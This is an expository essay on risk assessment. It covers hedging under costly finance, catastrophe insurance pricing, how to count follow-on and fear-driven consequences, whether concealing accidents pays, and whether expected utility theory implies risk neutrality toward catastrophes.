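A bank offers a hedge that pays Omega $100 million if the dollar rises and costs it $100 million if the dollar falls. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, where value is the returns on research plus any leftover cash.

| The dollar | Cash without hedge | Research without hedge | Value without hedge | Value with hedge |
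|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 100 | 100 | 160 | 290 |
| Stays stable | 200 | 200 | 290 | 290 |
| Falls | 300 | 200 | 390 | 290 |
| Average | 200 | 167 | 280 | 290 |

The hedge leaves the average cash flow at $200 million but raises the company's average value by $10 million. A risk-neutral owner would therefore pay up to $10 million for the hedge. Someone who saw only the cash flows would conclude that she was risk averse, since she paid to replace an uncertain cash flow with its average.

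The follow-on losses in this example also grow faster than the shortfall, because a company short of cash cancels its least valuable projects first. A shortfall of $100 million makes Omega give up research worth $30 million more than it costs. If a shortfall of $200 million stopped the research altogether, Omega would give up $90 million in net value, so the second $100 million would cause twice the follow-on loss of the first. If Omega could borrow at a fair price, it would cancel nothing and would not need the hedge.

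Froot and colleagues cite evidence that real companies face this problem. Share prices fall by about 3% when companies issue new shares, which makes managers reluctant to raise money that way. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988) found that companies cut investment by about 35 cents for each dollar of lost cash flow. But companies often lose cash and good investment opportunities at the same time. When oil prices halved in 1986, the equipment maker Dresser Industries cut its capital spending from $122 million to $71 million. Demand for oil equipment had also collapsed, so Dresser may have had less reason to invest.

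This overlap can reverse the argument. Babenko and Tserlukevich (2016), in *Embracing Risk*, showed that costly outside finance can discourage hedging, because a company can abandon investments that turn out badly and expand those that turn out well. Suppose Omega's research is worth most when the dollar falls, so that the third $100 million would then bring in $150 million. When the dollar rises, the second $100 million would bring in only $80 million. The hedge now takes away $100 million when the dollar falls, though Omega could have turned it into $150 million, and returns it when the dollar rises and Omega's best option is to keep it as cash. That costs the company $50 million in one case out of three, or about $17 million on average, so the same risk-neutral owner rejects the hedge.

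The theory explains how a risk-neutral company could look risk averse, but it doesn't show that real companies hedge for this reason. Managers whose salaries and savings depend on one company might hedge to protect themselves. One test is whether companies with plenty of spare cash hedge less than others, as they should if Froot and colleagues are right, or about as much, as they should if managers are protecting themselves. A fuller analysis of consequences is also easier for a company than for a regulator. A company's owners mainly want money, so every later consequence they care about eventually affects the company's value. A regulator also has to consider deaths, which it can't compare with financial losses until it decides how to value them.

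### What catastrophe insurance prices can show

Insurance against rare disasters usually costs well above the expected loss. The price can be high even if nobody involved is risk averse, so it doesn't by itself show that people are averse to large losses. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance each year of paying out $100 million, so the expected payment is $1 million. To be sure of paying, the insurer keeps $100 million in safe assets. If its investors want an extra 3% a year for leaving their money there, that adds $3 million and the policy costs $4 million, four times the expected loss.

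A company that buys this policy must consider a $100 million loss at least as bad as losing $400 million. If it is risk neutral, it must expect at least $300 million in follow-on losses. It might instead be risk averse, think the disaster is more likely than the insurer does, or have a lender who insists on insurance. The purchase shows that something beyond the direct loss matters to the buyer, which is consistent with the replacement claim but doesn't confirm it.

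Changes in insurance prices can be more informative than price levels. If earthquake insurance became more expensive after a hurricane, though the danger of earthquakes hadn't changed, a shortage of insurers' capital would be a better explanation than a fixed public aversion to catastrophes. The price would still reflect only losses that policyholders can claim. It would leave out most of the harm to people who lost their jobs because a factory two links down the supply chain had closed, and it would be little help in deciding how a society should weigh a hundred deaths in one accident.

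### Follow-on losses that level off

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, suggested that 50,000 deaths and 100,000 deaths would have fairly similar impacts on society. Either disaster would dominate public life for years and lead to similar inquiries and reforms. His *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities* (1980) proposed a model that uses separate scales for the direct personal impact of deaths and their indirect impact on society, then combines the two. The indirect impact can therefore level off while the direct impact keeps rising with every death.

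Suppose the societal impact equals another 30,000 deaths whether a disaster kills 50,000 people or 100,000. The totals are then 80,000 and 130,000, and the multiplier falls from 1.6 to 1.3. Preventing the second 50,000 deaths is still worth as much as preventing any other 50,000, but it doesn't reduce the societal impact. Given a choice between 50,000 certain deaths and a coin toss between none and 100,000, a risk-neutral analyst would take the coin toss, because its average total is 65,000 and the certain loss totals 80,000. Full accounting leads her to risk the larger disaster, just as it favored the gamble for the company whose certain loss was already over the threshold.

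Keeney's suggestion is a judgement, and no one could measure it directly without two such disasters to compare. It also can't hold for every larger number if Sunstein was right about the harm of losing 200 million Americans. The curve would then be fairly flat around 100,000 deaths and steep again at a scale where institutions stop working. An exponent fitted to one range would be wrong in the other, and almost all the accidents that analysts have good records of are far smaller than either.

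## How to include follow-on consequences in a risk assessment

To include follow-on consequences, an analyst continues her assessment past the accident and estimates what might happen in the following months or years, how likely each development is and what it would cost. Faber, Schubert and Baker divide the losses she should look for into three classes:

- direct consequences, such as deaths, injuries and damaged buildings;
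- indirect consequences through the event, where the damage itself spreads, as when a factory closes because its supplier has burned down;
- indirect consequences through society's reaction, where the loss comes from what customers, voters or officials do after they hear of the accident.

Follow-on consequences include both the spread of damage and people's reactions to the event, but different measures reduce them. Spare parts and emergency credit can stop damage from spreading, but they won't calm frightened customers. Some losses have both causes. If a plant needs six months of repairs and local opposition then keeps it shut for another year, the first six months of lost output are due to the damage and the rest to the reaction.

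Suppose a regulator can afford to prevent only one of two accidents, each with a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year. One is a leak at a plant that uses a new and frightening chemical process. The leak would do little damage, but the government might shut the plant in response. The other is a flood on a river whose dangers are well known. The amounts in the table are in millions of dollars and include a value for any deaths.

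| | Leak | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | 5 | 100 |
| Chance of further losses | 30% | 5% |
| Size of further losses | 400 | 200 |
| Average total loss per accident | 5 + 120 = 125 | 100 + 10 = 110 |
| Expected direct loss per year | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Expected total loss per year | 1.25 | 1.10 |

The flood is 20 times as bad as the leak if the regulator counts only direct losses, but the leak is worse if she counts all the consequences. No aversion factor could produce this reversal, because the two accidents are equally likely and any rule that gives a larger direct loss a worse score will rank the flood first, whether the exponent is 1.2 or 3.

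### Boundary and time horizon

The analyst first decides whose losses count. If the company that owns the plant pays a fine, the treasury gains what the company loses, so the fine is a cost to the company but not to the country. Kübler therefore discusses the total consequence to society alongside the question of liability.

The analyst also needs a time horizon. Suppose the shutdown costs $100 million a year for four years, while the flood's losses all occur within one year. If she counts only the first three years, she puts the shutdown at $300 million and the leak's expected loss at 0.01 × (5 + 90) = $0.95 million a year. The flood then ranks first only because she left out the fourth year of the shutdown. The horizon should therefore depend on how long the effects last, not on the length of a budget or a minister's term.

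Each loss is the difference between what happens after the accident and what would have happened without it. If the owner was going to close the plant in two years anyway, the shutdown costs only $200 million, and the leak's expected loss falls to $0.65 million. Gains count in the same way, including any reforms that nobody would have adopted without the accident.

Kübler's own model covers the whole life of a structure, including the revenue it earns and whether the owner rebuilds it after a failure. He shows that the design with the lowest expected cost also has the highest expected benefit if revenue doesn't depend on the design. But a plant that is less likely to shut down earns more on average, so an analyst who compares designs by cost alone has to count lost earnings as a cost.

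### Adding branches to the event tree

An event tree is a diagram that starts from one event and branches wherever things could turn out differently. The analyst finds the probability of any path by multiplying the probabilities of the branches along it. Many trees end when a fire is out or a flood has receded, but the analyst can add branches for what people do next.

For the leak, she might estimate a 60% chance that it becomes national news, and a 50% chance that the government shuts the plant if it does. Multiplying these gives the 30% in the table. Splitting the estimate lets her use different evidence for each part, such as newspaper archives for the first and the government's past decisions for the second. It also makes it easier to notice other ways the leak could lead to a shutdown. For example, inspectors might shut the plant even if the leak doesn't become national news. If they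 would do so in 10% of such cases, the chance of a shutdown rises by 4 percentage points (0.4 × 0.1), to 34%.

The branches may also depend on one another. Suppose a leak has a 30% chance of causing a shutdown and a 30% chance of causing a boycott of the company's other products. If both happen, the company goes bankrupt, which costs society another $500 million. If the shutdown and the boycott are independent, both happen in 9% of cases, and the bankruptcy adds $45 million to the average loss. If the same alarming news always causes both or neither, the bankruptcy adds $150 million. An analyst who gets both 30% estimates right can still badly underestimate the average loss from the leak by assuming that the two events are independent.

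### Estimating the chance and cost of a reaction

An analyst can estimate the chance of follow-on consequences from what happened after similar accidents. She needs to list all accidents of a certain kind before she looks at what followed them, because the ones people remember are often those that caused a strong reaction. Suppose eight of ten well-known leaks led to shutdowns, while another 40 leaks attracted no attention and led to none. The chance of a shutdown after a leak is then 8 in 50, or 16%, but an analyst who studied only the well-known leaks would put it at 80%. Studying the reactor accident at Three Mile Island but not the lesser-known one at Ginna would be the same mistake.

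Calculating expected loss also requires the average cost of a reaction, which may be very different from the usual cost. Suppose 80% of shutdowns cost $100 million and the other 20% drag on and cost $1.6 billion. The average is $400 million, as in the table. An analyst who entered the usual $100 million would put the leak's expected loss at only $0.35 million a year. She could easily make this mistake from past records, because five shutdowns have about a one in three chance of including none of the expensive ones.

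For a new technology, there may be no similar accidents. The analyst then has to rely on surveys, models or expert judgement, as the researchers who modelled the attack on Los Angeles did, and should give a range instead of a single figure.

### Removing double counting

A long list of follow-on consequences often includes the same loss under different names. Suppose the shut plant would have sold $100 million of its product in a year and spent $30 million making it. Its customers now buy the same amount at the same price from rival firms, which spend $90 million making it. The owner loses $70 million in profit and the rivals gain $10 million, so society loses $60 million, which is the extra cost of production. An analyst who added the owner's lost profit to the rivals' production costs would wrongly put the loss at $160 million.

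Other entries overlap less obviously. A fall in the company's share price already reflects the lost sales and fines that investors expect, so she can't add those as well. Compensation moves the cost of an injury from the victim to the company, but doesn't increase the total loss to society. House prices near the plant may fall partly because buyers are afraid of it, and she may have already counted that fear elsewhere. For each entry, she can ask who ends up worse off and whether that person's loss is already on the list.

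An aversion factor can cause the largest double count. If an agency includes economic disruption in a flood's total loss, then multiplies that total by a factor originally introduced to allow for the disruption, it counts the disruption twice. A regulator who moves to a full account of consequences therefore has to find out what the old factor was meant to cover.

### Testing how much each estimate matters

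Kübler describes how civil engineers traditionally deal with uncertainty. They start with a simple but conservative model and change one input at a time (a sensitivity analysis) to see how much each uncertain quantity affects the decision. They then put more work into modelling or controlling the quantities that matter.

For the leak and the flood, changing any of these estimates on its own would reverse the ranking:

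- the chance of a shutdown, if it is below 26.25% instead of 30%;
- the cost of a shutdown, if it is below $350 million instead of $400 million;
- the chance of further losses from the flood, if it is above 12.5% instead of 5%.

The estimate of the chance of a shutdown is the most worrying. If the chance is 3%, the leak's expected loss is 0.01 × (5 + 12) = $0.17 million a year, and the flood is more than six times as bad. Data on past leaks may not be enough to show which is worse either. If 3 out of 10 leaks led to shutdowns, standard statistical methods give a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%, which excludes 3% but includes the tipping point of 26.25%. Even 30 shutdowns after 100 leaks would give a range from about 21% to 40%, which still includes the tipping point. Few industries, and no new ones, have had a hundred comparable accidents.

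Society's reactions are hard to predict. This is a serious weakness of full analysis, because it does better than any aversion factor in the cases where those reactions matter most. A regulator who replaces an arbitrary exponent with an arbitrary 30% has gained less than she may think, but she now has an estimate that other analysts can test and revise with evidence, such as a survey or a better list of past leaks.

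Bayesian decision theory, which Kübler recommends, also lets her calculate what such evidence is worth. Suppose she thinks the chance of a shutdown is equally likely to be 3% or 57%, averaging 30%. Without further research, she prevents the leak and saves $1.25 million a year on average. If a study shows her that the chance is 3%, she prevents the flood instead and saves $1.10 million a year. If it shows that the chance is 57%, she prevents the leak and saves $2.33 million. The average saving with the study is about $1.72 million, so the study is worth about $0.47 million for every year the measure lasts. But a study that could only move her estimate to somewhere between 28% and 32% would be worth nothing for this choice, since she would prevent the leak either way.

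### Where to stop

Follow-on consequences have consequences of their own, so the analyst can't trace them all. She can stop when nothing she might plausibly add would change the decision. In the example, the leak's average total is $15 million more than the flood's. A further consequence of the flood with a 2% chance would have to cost at least $750 million to make up the difference, so she can ignore a possible $20 million fall in tourism. She could not ignore it so easily if the regulator had to decide how much to spend on flood protection, because every dollar of loss would then affect the answer.

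How soon an analyst can stop tracing follow-on losses also depends on how quickly they shrink as they spread. Suppose each dollar of loss leads to another 30 cents in the next round, then 9 cents and so on. The total, including the original dollar, is about $1.43, and an analyst who stops after two follow-on rounds has counted 97% of it. If each dollar leads to another 90 cents, the total is $10, and she has counted only 27% after two rounds. Supply chain losses after Japan's 2011 earthquake also shrank slowly.

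The analyst should go equally far with every option. A frightening new technology tends to attract more study than a river, and twenty imagined consequences of a leak will outweigh two of a flood even if the flood really has just as many. When she can't afford to study both in detail, cutting the longer list may give a fairer comparison than leaving the lists unequal. (None of this helps with consequences that nobody has thought of, which need a different treatment.)

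### Whether losses from mistaken fear should count

Suppose scientists find that the leaked chemical is harmless, but the government shuts the plant only because voters wrongly believe the chemical causes cancer. Under the three-part model, the $400 million still counts, because Faber and his colleagues include society's reactions even when they have no rational basis. The workers lose their jobs and customers pay more for the product whether or not the voters were right. An analyst who left out these losses would be describing how she thinks people should react instead of how they will.

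But the people who live beside the river can reasonably complain that if the regulator prevents the leak, their homes remain at risk because other people believe something false. Counting the reaction also rewards anyone who spreads alarm. If a rival company frightens enough voters to raise the chance of a shutdown from 3% to 30%, the value of preventing the leak rises from $0.17 million to $1.25 million a year, although the chemical is as harmless as before.

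The economist Paul Portney posed the best-known version of this problem in *Trouble in Happyville* (1992). He asks the reader to imagine being Director of Environmental Protection in a community of 1,000 adults, who all believe that a natural substance in their drinking water may cause cancer. Each would pay $1,000 to have it removed. The world's best risk assessors have tested the substance and are confident that it is harmless. The Director has explained this repeatedly and well, but the residents don't trust officials and are still afraid. Portney first tried the problem on his colleagues at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, and some of their answers surprised him.

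Suppose treating the water would cost $600,000. The residents are willing to pay $1 million in total, so a Director who defers to their wishes would treat it. A Director who wants to prevent cancer would see no benefit, and might prefer to spend the money on road safety.

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, call the first Director populist, because he maximises social welfare according to the citizens' pessimistic beliefs, and the second paternalistic, because he uses his own. They find that the paternalist may treat the water too, because he must consider how citizens respond to regulation. Frightened residents may, for example, stop drinking from the tap. If each would otherwise spend $700 on bottled water over the life of the treatment equipment, but would return to the tap once the water was treated, treatment would save them $700,000 in total. This is more than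 the treatment costs, so even a Director who is certain the water is safe should pay to treat it.

The result depends on what the residents would do. If they distrusted the treatment as much as they distrust the Director, they would go on buying bottles and the equipment would save nothing. The equipment would also fail the test if they spent only $300 each on bottles, unless the Director counted something else.

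He could, for example, add the fear itself. In *Fear Assessment*, Adler (2004) proposes that regulators count "fear-days" the way they already count days of headache or cough. For headaches, they predict how many days a regulation would prevent and multiply by a standard price per day, based on interviews about what people would pay to avoid one. Suppose treatment would spare each resident 30 fear-days at $15 a day, or $450. Adding the $300 for bottled water brings the benefit to $750 per resident and $750,000 in total, so treatment again passes.

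Adler's argument is persuasive, since a sleepless night is unpleasant even if its cause is imaginary, but the price put on worry is less certain. Like the survey evidence on catastrophe aversion, it comes from hypothetical questions, and one standard price would treat mild worry and terror alike. The Director also can't add the $750 to the $1,000 that each resident would pay for treatment, because the $1,000 presumably already includes relief from worry and the savings on bottled water.

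These arguments distinguish imagined harm from the harm that fear causes. The cancers in Happyville are imaginary, and a Director who trusts the tests should give them no weight, however much the residents would pay to prevent them. The bottled water and the sleepless nights are real harms. So are the job losses when a government shuts a harmless plant, whose workers may never have been afraid of it. It seems right to count these real harms, because the alternative is to ignore losses to people who did nothing wrong. But counting them still leaves the people beside the river worse off than they would be if everyone else understood the chemistry.

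Real communities are also rarely unanimous about a danger. In their earlier article *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ*, Salanié and Treich (2005) treat this disagreement as a fundamental aspect of the risk, and note that perceptions vary within the public as well as between the public and experts. If only half of Happyville is afraid, treating the water makes the other 500 residents pay for something they don't want. Giving the frightened half home filters at $500 each would cost $250,000 and might bring them nearly the same relief. A regulator who looks only at the average level of fear would miss this option.

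Sunstein has long argued that people feeling a strong emotion think about how bad an outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is. He therefore wants officials to correct such fears where they can before regulating in response to them. In *Costs and Benefits*, a chapter of his book *Laws of Fear*, he describes cost-benefit analysis as a popular alternative to taking precautions blindly, but he rejects the view that economic efficiency is the only goal of regulation. In his view, a democratic society may knowingly choose protection that costs more than it saves. On this view, a Director would have a better reason to respect the Happyville residents' choice of treatment if they understood the tests and still wanted water free of the substance than if they had got the facts wrong.

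Officials seldom know that a fear is mistaken, although Portney's thought experiment assumes that the assessors are right. Even a leak of a harmless chemical may be good evidence that the managers are careless, and people who demand a shutdown may be reasoning sensibly. An agency that can dismiss any unwelcome reaction as irrational will probably do so too often, so it should have to show that the public has misjudged the risk before it discounts the reaction.

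### Officials who protect themselves

Once lost trust counts as a consequence, officials can spend public money on protecting their own reputations. Suppose the chance of a shutdown is really 3%, which puts the leak well below the flood. The head of the agency adds a 60% chance that the leak would damage public confidence in the agency, and values that damage at $200 million. The leak's average total rises from $17 million to $137 million, and it now ranks first. She may sincerely believe the figure, but like the French administrators who seemed so averse to large accidents, she may be thinking of her own job, which a leak, unlike a flood, would threaten.

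Some of the $200 million could represent real harm to the public. If people stop believing the agency, they may ignore its next warning, and some of them may die. She should then include those deaths in the assessment, estimating how many people would ignore a warning and how often a warning would matter. Whatever remains of the $200 million after she has listed all such effects is a loss to her and her colleagues, and the public has no reason to pay for it. One test is whether the loss would disappear if a different agency took over the work. The embarrassment would disappear, but people might still ignore flood warnings out of habit.

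A company differs because it spends its own money, and its owners may reasonably pay to protect its reputation. But its managers can confuse their career interests with the owners' interests, as they might when they hedge. In both cases, an outside analyst with nothing to lose from an accident is a useful check, particularly on estimates of lost trust, since few people can compare a figure like $200 million with any record.

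### Concealment and honest communication

If a risk assessment treats lost trust only as a cost, hiding the accident is the cheapest way to avoid it. With the original figures, a leak that nobody hears about costs $5 million instead of an average of $125 million. An analyst who entered secrecy as a safety measure would value it at $1.2 million a year, nearly as much as preventing the leak.

One reply is that people may find out. Suppose that discovery of a hidden leak would always lead to a shutdown, and that anger over the secrecy would double the cost of the shutdown to $800 million. Hiding the leak then has a higher expected cost than disclosing it if the chance of discovery is above 15%. But this is a weak defence of honesty, because by the same reasoning a company that is good enough at keeping secrets should hide the leak.

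A fuller account would also include how people use information about the leak. Suppose the leak came from a fault that other plants of the same design share, and that unless their owners hear about it, there is a 10% chance of an explosion costing $2 billion. The company can repair its own plant in secret, but its silence adds an average loss of $200 million elsewhere. Hiding the leak then costs $205 million on average, even if nobody discovers the secret, compared with $125 million for admitting it. Neighbours who know about a leak can also move away, see a doctor or vote for stricter inspection. If they had trusted the plant more than it deserved, their loss of trust corrects a mistake and may prevent later harm.

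In other cases the truth may have no practical use, and the calculation will then favour silence. Someone who still thinks officials should tell the public about a leak needs a reason other than consequences, such as a right to know what one's neighbours have released into the air. A regulator can respect such a reason by requiring disclosure in every case and using the analysis only to compare options that include it.

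American drinking water shows that such a requirement needs enforcement. According to *Disclosing Contaminants to Improve Drinking Water Safety*, a case study from the Transparency Policy Project, the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 required water systems to notify customers when they broke federal limits on contaminants, but they often did not. Public attention turned to the problem in 1993, when a microbe in Milwaukee's water made 400,000 people sick and killed more than 50. Congress later required water systems to send their customers regular reports on contaminants. The outbreak shows how much customers may have at stake when a supplier decides what to tell them, though it doesn't prove that missing notices caused any of the deaths in Milwaukee.

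Adler's method would also count the fear that warnings cause. Suppose that telling 1,000 people about a real contaminant causes each of them 20 fear-days at $15 a day, for a total of $300,000. If the warning leads them to take precautions that prevent an average of 0.1 deaths, that benefit is worth $800,000 at the usual value of a statistical life. The warning is therefore worth giving, but an analyst who counted only the fear would advise against it.

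Honest communication can also reduce the loss from a reaction, so it belongs in the analysis as a measure with its own cost and effect. Suppose the 30% chance of a shutdown is made up of a 5% chance that the plant needs long repairs and a 25% chance that a frightened public forces it to close. If good information halves the 25%, the chance of a shutdown falls to 17.5% and the leak's expected loss falls from $1.25 million to $0.75 million a year. The regulator should therefore be willing to spend up to $500,000 a year on the information. The leak would then rank below the flood, so she could spend the rest of her budget protecting the people beside the river, who would otherwise lose out because other people fear the leak.

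The estimate that information would halve the fear also needs evidence. The Director of Happyville had already explained the tests as well as anyone could, but it made no difference because the residents didn't trust him. Salanié and Treich suggest that public authorities may fail to reconcile conflicting views of a risk because they lack credibility. Another leaflet from the same office would probably do little to reduce the fear. Letting the residents choose their own laboratory to test the water might do more, and the town could try this in one neighbourhood before paying for a treatment plant.

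## Expected utility when every consequence is described

An analyst who has listed every consequence of an accident and given each a probability still needs a rule for comparing her options. So far the risk-neutral analyst has compared their average total losses. In the standard theory of rational choice, she compares their average utilities instead, and utility need not be proportional to deaths or dollars.

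### The axioms and what they leave open

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between lotteries obey certain axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. A lottery here is any set of outcomes with their probabilities, so the chemical plant and the road are both lotteries. The main axioms are these:

- completeness: for any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent;
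- transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C;
- continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B;
- independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is identical.

Suppose a regulator prefers 50 certain deaths to a coin toss between none and 100. She then learns that either will happen only if a valve fails, which has a 1 in 10 chance, and that otherwise nobody will die. She is now comparing a 10% chance of 50 deaths with a 5% chance of 100. Independence requires her to keep her preference, because her choice makes no difference if the valve holds, and if it fails she faces the original choice. (Some rival theories drop this axiom.)

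Her choices also determine her utilities. If no deaths score 0 and 100 deaths score 100, with higher scores being worse, we can find the score for 50 deaths by asking her what chance of 100 deaths would be as bad as 50 certain deaths. If she answers 40%, then 50 deaths score 40. A coin toss between no deaths and 100 deaths scores 50, which is worse, so she is averse to catastrophes over this range. An answer of 50% would make her risk neutral, and 60% would make her catastrophe-accepting. All three answers are compatible with every axiom.

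The theorem therefore fixes how she combines utilities (she multiplies each by its probability and adds the results), but not how utility depends on the number of deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this kind of theory a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate.

### The missing premise

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an outcome is something a person cares about for its own sake. In one of its examples, "I have a bathing suit" is not an outcome, because the suit is worth more to its owner if her friends go to the beach than if they play tennis. "A hundred people die" is incomplete in the same way if the regulator also cares whether the survivors lose their jobs. She has to trace the follow-on consequences before she can assign utilities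 properly, so expected utility theory supports the recommendation to count them.

A complete list of consequences doesn't by itself justify risk neutrality. Suppose one accident has a total loss equal to 140 deaths and another has a total loss equal to 280. Someone can agree with both totals and still think the second accident is more than twice as bad. To rule this out, anyone who claims that a fuller analysis of consequences can replace aversion to catastrophic risk must also assume that utility falls in proportion to the total loss.

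She might try to establish it by asking how bad the outcomes are when they are certain. But *Expected utility* (2002) reports that the statistician Leonard Savage warned against confusing von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility with the older idea of utility in situations without risk, and that the economist Kenneth Arrow called measurable utility under certainty meaningless. On their view, the score of 40 for 50 deaths only summarises the regulator's choices between risks. Unless utility also measures how bad the outcomes are, she could have that score and still say that every death is equally bad.

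### Whether equal lives imply risk neutrality

Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues argued in 1988 that officials have a moral obligation to save as many lives as possible, which they took to imply risk neutrality. Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi likewise wanted to judge safety policy by lives saved. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, quotes both in the course of disagreeing with them. The argument has roughly these steps:

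1. Each person's death counts as much as anyone else's.
2. So *N* deaths are *N* times as bad as one.
3. So the better of two risks is the one with fewer expected deaths.

The first step is hard to reject, but the second doesn't follow from it. A power model with α at 1.2 scores 100 deaths as 251 whoever dies, so it favours nobody. The second step requires the further assumption that a death is equally bad however many other people die. This is plausible for the victim, who loses the same years of life either way, but less obvious for society as a whole.

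The third step depends on the link between badness and utility, which the phrase "as many lives as possible" can't establish. Suppose a rescue team can save 50 of 100 trapped miners for certain, or try a method with a 51% chance of saving all of them and a 49% chance of saving none. The second plan saves more people on average, but almost half the time it leaves 50 people dead whom the first would have saved. The phrase could describe either plan. Reading it as "the highest expected number" assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

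A better argument starts from what the people in danger want. Linnerooth-Buyer compares a group of 1,000 people who each face a separate 1 in 1,000 risk of death with a group of 1,000 who face a 1 in 1,000 chance that one event kills them all. Each person's risk is the same in both groups. If people care only about surviving, they should pay the same to remove either risk. At $8 million per statistical life, that is $8,000 each, or $8 million for either group. A regulator who spent more on the second group would then be paying for something that nobody in it wanted.

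Linnerooth-Buyer replies that this result assumes that the people at risk care only about their chance of survival and that nobody else would pay to protect them. Both assumptions are false, since people also care how they die, and their friends and relatives care too. But dropping the assumptions doesn't clearly favour catastrophe aversion. She notes that Zeckhauser once reasoned that people might pay less to prevent a catastrophe, because when whole families die together fewer are left to grieve. A full analysis also already includes much of what outsiders would pay to protect, such as a town's school or its only hospital. The argument would then fail only if enough people would pay extra to avoid a large death toll as such, and most of the surveys found few who would.

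### Lives lost by spending elsewhere

Another argument for risk neutrality is that aversion in one field leads to more deaths in another. Slovic and colleagues presented their students with two safety rules. One would save an average of 27 lives a year from a rare accident that kills 300 people, and the other would save 30 lives a year from accidents that kill one. A regulator who applied an exponent of 1.2 to the number of deaths in each accident would choose the first rule, and three more people would die each year on average.

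Some proponents of risk neutrality hold the government responsible for such deaths. Linnerooth-Buyer answers that nearly all spending, public or private, involves some loss of life, so the same reasoning would condemn every programme that doesn't lengthen life. This is a good defence of parks and theatres, which offer something other than safety, but it is weaker here because both rules offer only safety. Expected utility theory allows the regulator to judge that reducing the chance of 300 deaths at once is worth three extra deaths a year, but comparing the two rules requires her to say so explicitly.

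The argument is stronger against a government whose agencies have different attitudes to risk. Suppose one agency must choose between 76 certain deaths and a 75% chance of 100, and cautiously accepts the 76. Another must choose between 75 certain deaths and a 75% chance of 100, and takes the gamble. Together they face a 75% chance of 176 deaths and a 25% chance of 76. If both had chosen the other way, the totals would have been 175 and 75 with the same odds, so their inconsistency causes one extra death in either case.

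*Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* (Rabin and Bazerman, 2019) describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman that has the same structure but uses money. In one choice 84% of people took the cautious option, and in the other 87% gambled. Only 3% chose the combination that left them $10 better off with the same odds. This is a good reason for a government to have a consistent attitude to risk, but that attitude could be aversion.

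### Averaging over many decisions

Rabin and Bazerman argue mainly that people should be nearly risk neutral about modest risks because they face thousands of them in a lifetime, and the good and bad results largely cancel out. Their best-known example comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who wrote in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) that he had offered some colleagues a coin toss in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such bets. The average gain from 100 bets is $5,000, and the chance of losing any money is about 1 in 2,300.

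People often underestimate how safe such a package is. Rabin and Bazerman report that Benartzi and Thaler offered students 150 favourable gambles that together had a 1 in 300 chance of losing money. The students guessed that the chance was about 1 in 4, and only 49% accepted. When the researchers showed them a picture of the possible results, 90% accepted.

The same argument works for a regulator with many small, independent hazards. If each of 1,000 level crossings has a 1% chance a year of killing one person, total deaths will average 10 a year and hardly ever exceed 20. Paying extra for certainty at each crossing would do little to reduce uncertainty about the total.

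Samuelson, however, thought his colleague was making a mistake. He proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach must also refuse the package. The easiest proof starts from the hundredth bet, which he would refuse however the others had turned out. Knowing this, he would treat the ninety-ninth as the last and refuse it too, and so on back to the first. Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?* shows that the proof depends on a dominance principle: if someone would rather not add another bet to a package, whatever the package pays out, she must prefer the package without it. Expected utility theory includes this principle, but Stefánsson thinks that people who consider risk aversion rational have good reason to reject it.

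Samuelson also explained why insurance works even though adding bets increases the largest possible loss. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers doubles the most it could lose. If it also doubles the number of its owners, the most each owner could lose stays the same, and a loss that large becomes less likely. Samuelson's colleague should therefore have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1, which would have divided the original risk instead of multiplying it.

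Averaging doesn't help much with catastrophes, partly because they are rare. Suppose a country has 1,000 plants, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of an accident that would kill 100,000 people. On average, the country would have one such accident a century. But in any given century there is a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more, so the actual toll may be far from the average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to long-run arguments for expected utility, since people make many important decisions only a few times.

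Averaging also fails when the losses share a cause. Linnerooth-Buyer borrows an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser about two drugs that work equally well. The first gives each patient a 1 in 1,000 risk of cancer. The second has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of giving every patient a 1 in 100 risk. Each patient's overall risk is the same with either drug. If a million people take the first drug, the number of cancers will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. If they take the second, there will probably be none, but there is a 10% chance of about 10,000. Treating more patients makes the first drug's total more predictable relative to its size, but it doesn't change the 10% chance that the second drug is dangerous.

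Rabin and Bazerman accept these limits, allowing for risk aversion when a firm's survival is at stake, when medium-sized risks are highly correlated and when a loss would be catastrophic. Their case for risk neutrality is persuasive for warranties and ordinary business projects, but it does not cover the accidents that catastrophe aversion is about.

### Dividing the loss among taxpayers

Even when a government can't average over many accidents, it can divide the cost of one among taxpayers. In 1970 Arrow and the economist Robert Lind proved that, under certain conditions, the total cost of bearing a public project's risk approaches zero as more taxpayers share it. The government should then judge the project by its expected value, even though every taxpayer is risk averse.

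Suppose a project has an even chance of gaining or losing $100 million, and a million taxpayers share the result equally. Each gains or loses $100. If each has $100,000 and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, she would pay about five cents to avoid the risk, or $50,000 in total across all taxpayers. With ten million taxpayers, each gains or loses $10 and would pay about a twentieth of a cent to avoid the risk. The total falls to $5,000 because the number of taxpayers rises tenfold while the amount each would pay falls a hundredfold.

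This result requires that each share be small and that the project's returns be unrelated to the taxpayers' other income. A catastrophe may violate both conditions. If the million taxpayers together faced an even chance of gaining or losing $50 billion, each could lose half her wealth and would pay about $13,400 to avoid the gamble, for a total of $13.4 billion. The stake is 500 times as large as before, but the cost of the risk is more than 250,000 times as large. A disaster that also causes a recession violates the second condition, because people bear its losses when their other income is low.

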